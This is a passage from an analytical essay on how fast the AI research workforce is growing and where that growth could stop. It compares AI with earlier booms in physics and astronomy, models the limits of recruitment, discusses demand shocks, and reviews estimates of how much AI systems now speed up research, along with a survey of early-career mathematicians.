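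The prediction has held for China so far. India has a younger population than China and a larger gap to close, but there are too few official counts to show how fast the gap is closing.

Migration adds less to the world total. A biologist who moves from India to the United States adds to it only if she could not have found a research post at home, which is quite likely because India has so few. Otherwise, India's loss offsets the American gain. Only about 3 per cent of students study abroad, so migration could grow a great deal.

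Even modest migration can make up for the loss of researchers in a country with a shrinking workforce. The United States averaged 1.8 births per woman in 2015–2020. At that rate, a workforce without immigration would eventually shrink by about 0.5 per cent a year. If the share of workers doing research stayed constant, the country would then lose about 8,400 of its 1.64 million researchers each year. In 2024, people on temporary visas earned about 17,500 American doctorates in science and engineering. If half of these graduates stayed and did research, they would replace the researchers lost.

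## What the record implies for the AI research workforce

AI research is growing several times faster than science as a whole. The number of people who post computer science preprints, a group that includes many AI researchers, has been doubling about every four years, while the number of researchers worldwide doubles about every twenty. A field that kept doubling every four years would run out of scientists to recruit within a few decades. The postwar booms in physics and astronomy ended long before they reached that limit because governments stopped increasing funding, and the AI boom could end the same way.

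### How fast the field is growing

Official counts of researchers have no separate category for AI, so estimates of how many people work on it have to come from papers, authors or company staff.

Conference papers provide the longest record of the field's growth. NeurIPS is one of the largest conferences on machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn from data. It had 90 papers in 1987, according to Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics, and accepted 5,290 in 2025 (NeurIPS, 2025). The number of papers grew by 11 per cent a year over those 38 years, so the field was growing faster than science as a whole long before the present boom. Submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Interest was still rising in 2026, when the conference received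 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than the year before (NeurIPS, 2026).

Submissions to ICLR, a similar conference, have grown much faster. *Record-Breaking Submissions*, by the forum user root, lists 4,955 for 2023 and 19,797 for 2026. The total rose 70 per cent from 2025 to 2026 alone, and the number of researchers can hardly have grown that fast. Resubmission probably explains little of the growth from 2023 to 2025. Authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference, which inflates the totals, but ICLR's acceptance rate stayed at 31 or 32 per cent in those years. A likelier cause is that each researcher now submits more papers, perhaps because language models do some of the writing and coding.

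Preprint counts have the same weakness. MoClaw, a company blog, counted 17,000 papers in three AI categories of the main preprint server in 2018 and 115,000 in 2025. It left out computer vision, which would raise the count by about half. Poleg's *Authors per AI Research Paper* shows, with data since 1990, that teams have also grown, so counting the names on papers can overstate the number of researchers too.

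Growth varies widely between countries. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks new technologies, found that between 2019 and 2024 the number of AI articles in English grew by 119 per cent in China and by 35 per cent in the United States.

Company staff has grown fastest. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in March 2025, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. A year later OpenAI had 4,500 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Slop. The Information reported that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, grew from 85 people to 300 within a year. By June 2026 it had roughly 5,000, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*.

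Many of these employees do no research. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found that the recent increase in job openings at AI companies was particularly concentrated in technical roles that help clients use the products. It also warns that staff counts are not comparable between companies, because its figure for Google covers only the main AI division, while its figure for OpenAI includes support staff.

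| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted at NeurIPS | 1987–2025 | 11% | 6.5 years |
| Submissions to NeurIPS | 2020–2025 | 18% | 4.2 years |
| Submissions to ICLR | 2023–2026 | 59% | 1.5 years |
| AI preprints | 2018–2025 | 31% | 2.5 years |
| AI articles, China | 2019–2024 | 17% | 4.4 years |
| AI articles, United States | 2019–2024 | 6% | 11.5 years |
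| Authors of computer science preprints | 2021–2025 | 19% | 4.0 years |
| American computer science doctorates | 2004–2024 | about 6% | about 11 years |
| OpenAI staff | 2021–2025 | about 80% | about 14 months |
| OpenAI staff | 2025–2026 | 50% | 20 months |

Of these measures, Li and colleagues' count of authors is the closest to a count of people. Its growth rate could be too low for AI, which is probably growing faster than the rest of computer science, or too high, because more computer scientists now post preprints. A reasonable guess is that the number of AI researchers is growing by about 20 per cent a year, but the rate could easily be 15 or 30 per cent.

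Universities are not training people nearly that fast. The number of American doctorates in computer science has been doubling only about every eleven years, so most new AI researchers must come from somewhere else. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that about three-quarters of people posting their first computer science preprint had already published elsewhere.

### Forecasts from the size of the workforce

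Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours first published the closest modern counterpart to Price's argument in *The case for AGI by 2030* (Todd, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Todd argues that each improvement in AI training methods makes the next one harder to find, so steady progress needs an exponentially growing research workforce. If that workforce has to double every one to three years, the supply of talented people will run out. He expects growth to continue easily to the end of the decade and to slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can replace researchers by then.

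Growth in computing power may slow at about the same time. 80,000 Hours estimates that the computing power available for AI triples each year, but that limits on chip production could cut this growth to about 50 per cent a year from 2029. If growth in both computing power and the number of researchers slowed sharply, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

Todd's date for the slowdown depends on how fast the workforce is growing. One figure he uses is the number of machine-learning papers, which doubles about every two years, but the number of papers has been growing faster than the number of researchers. If the talent pool allows four more doublings, a workforce that doubles every two years would exhaust it in eight years, and one that doubles every four years would take sixteen. The slower rate would move the slowdown from the early 2030s to the early 2040s. Todd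 avoids Price's mistake of fixing the shape of the curve in advance, and he names the development that would make his forecast fail.

*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* extrapolates the growth in company staff to July 2033, when OpenAI would have 1.8 million employees and Anthropic 2.4 million. Together with Google DeepMind, they would employ about two-thirds as many people as the American technology industry does now. Price used such numbers to show that growth had to stop. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* calls these figures "not completely absurd", because Walmart and Amazon are about as large. It expects shortages of particular skills but no hard limit on hiring before 2033.

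Each of the two companies would then employ more people than there are researchers in the United States today. To reach that size from its 2026 staff, OpenAI would have to double its headcount about every ten months. At its most recent growth rate, doubling took twenty months, and even the plan to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026 implies doubling only about every eleven months.

In *AI 2030*, Epoch AI treats the growth of computing power as the main guide to AI progress, and expects computing, investment and the other trends it follows to keep growing exponentially to 2030. If computing power matters most, the number of AI researchers could level off without slowing AI progress much.

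### Which past growth AI resembles

A forecast based on the past needs a reference class, a set of earlier cases likely to resemble the new one. Science as a whole is the most familiar choice, and its record suggests that growth slows gently and never stops. But science can grow faster than the population only by employing a larger share of all workers, whereas a single field can also draw people from other fields. AI is growing about six times as fast as science, so for now its growth is mostly changing what researchers work on.

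Countries that started late, such as South Korea and China, have come closer to the growth rate of AI research. Their numbers of researchers grew by 8 to 11 per cent a year in the 2000s. They were building research systems that richer countries already had, and could see roughly how many researchers those systems employed. AI research as a whole has no larger example to catch up with, so the comparison works better for national AI workforces. China already publishes far more AI articles than the United States but fewer per inhabitant, so its output could keep growing faster than that of the United States for some time and then slow gradually, as the growth of South Korea's research workforce did.

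Booms in single fields are the best historical comparison for the AI research workforce. Between 1945 and 1975, the number of authors in physics, astronomy and the earth sciences grew by 10 to 11 per cent a year, much faster than science as a whole is growing now. A few government agencies paid for much of the expansion in physics and astronomy for their own purposes, as a few companies and their investors now do in AI.

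Such fields have followed very different paths after their booms. The yearly number of papers on determinants and matrices levelled off after 120 years of exponential growth. American physics doctorates fell by nearly half within a decade of their peak, while astronomy has kept growing at less than half its boom rate. If AI follows astronomy or physics, its growth will slow sharply within a few years, but the number of people who publish in the field will keep rising.

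There are few cases here, and the booms in two of them, physics and astronomy, ended at nearly the same time and for related reasons. Historians also tend to notice booms that ended, so the set may leave out fields that grew quickly for a century without a break. These cases are better evidence that growth can stop suddenly than that it is likely to do so in any particular decade.

### How long a field can outgrow science

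A simple example shows how soon a fast-growing field meets the limits of science as a whole. Suppose that AI has 2 per cent of all researchers and grows by 25 per cent a year, while science grows by 4 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and measured ones should replace them when they exist. After t years, AI's share of all researchers is:

share = 2% × (1.25 / 1.04)^t

The share grows by about 20 per cent a year. It reaches 10 per cent in about 9 years and 100 per cent in about 21.

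| Starting share | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 16 | 25 | 29 |
| 1% | 13 | 21 | 25 |
| 2% | 9 | 18 | 21 |
| 4% | 5 | 14 | 18 |
| 8% | 1 | 10 | 14 |

Halving the starting share delays every date by less than four years. The growth rate matters more. Starting from 2 per cent, a field that grows by 18 per cent a year takes 31 years to absorb all of science, and one that grows by 40 per cent takes 13.

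Other fields would be affected much earlier. Once 16 per cent of all researchers work in AI, growth of 25 per cent a year adds as many people to the field as all of science gains. The example reaches that point in about eleven years. After that, the other fields combined would have to shrink for AI to keep growing at the same rate. Universities and governments would probably resist this, since they need people to teach chemistry and study diseases.

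In 2025, 308,583 people posted a computer science preprint, equal to 2.6 per cent of the 11.7 million researchers the world probably has now. If their number keeps growing by 19 per cent a year and the total number of researchers by 3.3 per cent, their share will reach 10 per cent in about ten years and 100 per cent in 26. Counting only the 68,081 who published in both 2021 and 2025 lowers the current share to 0.6 per cent and delays both dates by about eleven years. These are rough estimates that compare a headcount with full-time equivalents and include computer scientists who do not work on AI.

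AI research can also draw on people who are not researchers. In the average OECD country, researchers make up 1.1 per cent of employment, and software and other computing professionals 3.1 per cent. If the two groups did not overlap, combining them would make the pool nearly four times as large. At the growth rates in the example, that would postpone the final date by only about seven years. Recruits from developing countries would postpone it further, and the world has plenty of room to raise its research share.

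Relabelling can also inflate the count of AI researchers. A biologist who trains a model to predict protein shapes may count as an AI researcher and still be a biologist. If most scientists one day publish work that involves AI, the field's share could approach 100 per cent without anybody leaving another subject, and "AI researcher" would no longer describe a separate workforce.

Growth certainly has a limit, but reasonable assumptions put it anywhere from 13 to nearly 40 years away. Price faced the same uncertainty in 1965, and his dates were wrong because the rich countries found new recruits. A forecaster can avoid that mistake by giving a range of dates and stating which pool of people they expect to run out.

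### When demand gives way first

The supply of people may never limit the AI research workforce, because demand for researchers can fall first, as it did in American physics. AI companies depend on customers and investors. 80,000 Hours describes a race in which each generation of models has to earn enough to pay for training the next, more expensive one. If revenue falls behind training costs, companies may cut research jobs even when there are plenty of good applicants.

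As in postwar physics, even a mild slowdown would hit new entrants hard. Suppose a field loses 5 per cent of its people each year. If its annual growth drops from 25 to 10 per cent, the posts that employers fill each year fall from 30 to 15 per cent of the workforce. The field would still double about every seven years, so its total size would show little sign of the problem.

High pay does not rule out a later shortage of jobs. OpenAI is valued at roughly $187 million per employee, according to The Slop, so it can afford to bid for people, and high salaries suggest that talent is scarce. But Price described the same scarcity in the 1960s, and within a decade physicists were competing for few jobs. A high valuation also depends on expected profits, which can change much faster than the number of trained people.

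The ease of retraining is a better reason to doubt the comparison with postwar physics. Physicists needed years of graduate school, whereas many AI researchers arrive from neighbouring fields with most of the skills they need. The supply of researchers can therefore follow demand more closely, and people who lose a job in AI may be able to return to their old subject or to ordinary software work. This makes a bust less painful for them, though it could also make the number of AI researchers fall faster.

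Because AI is concentrated in a few firms, a handful of executives can decide to stop hiring in the same quarter, much as a few federal agencies did around 1970. But OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 9,500 employees in the first half of 2026, equal to 3 per cent of the people who wrote computer science preprints. Universities produce much of the published research. The Prompt Index's *The ChatGPT Effect on AI Research Networks* reports that, among 2025 papers in one AI category with identified affiliations, 65 per cent had only academic authors and 9 per cent had only company authors. These shares understate companies' part in research because companies publish less of what they do. Even so, layoffs at the leading firms would directly affect only a small fraction of the field. The larger danger is that the layoffs would lead students and universities to lose interest.

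The leading American companies also have fewer foreign recruits to draw on. The number of AI researchers and developers who move to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Most of those who stay away can do AI research elsewhere, so the decline affects where the work happens much more than the number of researchers worldwide.

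### Research done by AI systems

Price used the number of scientists to measure how much research was going on. This measure works less well when AI systems do part of the research, because the amount of research can then rise while the number of scientists stays the same.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

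The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many tests. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the present acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check all of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

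Some of the credit may belong to computing power. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), Karthik Tadepalli points out that researchers need computers to test their ideas and that computers need researchers to give them something worth running. He uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

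Doubling both labour and computing power doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 per cent. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Once he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration, while Tadepalli is concerned with the computing power used for research. He thinks Anthropic had reason to expand the latter because AI had made its researchers more productive. Whether that expansion counts as an effect of AI depends partly on how one defines such an effect.

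The same equation gives a rough estimate of how much human labour AI might be replacing. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, it has raised the rate of progress by a factor of 1.8. Without AI or extra computing power, that increase would take 2.9 times as many researchers. On these assumptions, AI does the work of nearly two additional researchers for each one the company employs. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for the acceleration implies about 1.7 times as many researchers, or 0.7 of an additional researcher for each one employed.

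Kwa (2026) reached a similar result from data on code output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic models, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with this estimate, which assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before.

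The number of human researchers remains the right measure for questions about careers, universities and the share of the population that does science. Measuring the amount of research also requires another figure, such as spending on AI systems or computing power for experiments. The OECD's definition of a researcher covers only people, so if a laboratory replaced half its researchers with software, official counts would show its research workforce halved, even if it made more discoveries than before.

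### Whether employers will want more researchers

AI could end the growth of the human workforce by making new recruits unnecessary. A company can start another thousand copies of a model whenever it has the computing power, whereas a new scientist takes years to train. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at market prices, was doubling roughly every month in October 2026. The company's most recent doubling of staff had taken twenty months. The monthly rate cannot last long, since it would multiply usage about 4,000-fold in a year, but it shows that a laboratory can add AI labour much faster than people.

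The gains could also compound, because better models speed up the work on their successors. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and has plausibly automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. If Todd is right, AI would take over the research before the human talent pool runs out.

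METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and most of the measurements come from tasks with clear answers, whereas much research consists of deciding which problem is worth solving and whether a surprising result is real.

Those tasks are the basis of the opposite case. 80,000 Hours gives the example of engineers who become ten times as productive at coding. If coding is half their work, their total productivity only about doubles, because the rest takes as long as before. People then remain the bottleneck, and each becomes more valuable because they can direct a lot of AI labour.

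However, greater productivity leads to more research jobs only when demand for research grows by more than productivity does. Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 researchers doubles the output of each one. It would then need only 750 people to produce 50 per cent more research than before, and 1,500 to produce three times as much. The same is true of universities, except that many of their posts depend on how many students they teach, so some researchers would keep their jobs even if AI could do their research.

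OpenAI's plan to hire thousands of people in 2026 suggests that AI has not yet reduced companies' demand for staff. The plan is weaker evidence about demand for researchers, because much of the recent growth in openings has been in jobs that help customers use AI. A better test would be to track how many research jobs AI companies advertise each year for several years.

Expectations can reduce the supply of scientists before demand changes. Mathematics is the clearest case so far, because AI systems can already prove important new theorems. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions. In the survey, 69.9 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over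 the previous couple of months.

Respondents who reported a lower chance of staying had not necessarily decided to leave. Someone whose chance fell from 90 per cent to 85 gave the same answer as someone who had almost given up. Brandenberger and colleagues describe the survey as an "informal temperature check", and people who were worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. On the other hand, nearly all the answers came before 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems, so people may have become more pessimistic since.

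The respondents disagreed about future demand. One feared that administrators would choose 2,000 in AI usage fees over a postdoctoral grant of 40,000 a year. Another thought it equally plausible that universities would fund fewer mathematicians or need more of them to keep up with AI. Some worried less about finding a post than about what they would contribute five or ten years later.

If many of them do leave, the number of new mathematicians will fall long before the total number working does. Some may join the AI workforce, as one respondent was considering a move into AI safety. AI research could then keep recruiting quickly for a while, partly because AI had made mathematics less attractive.
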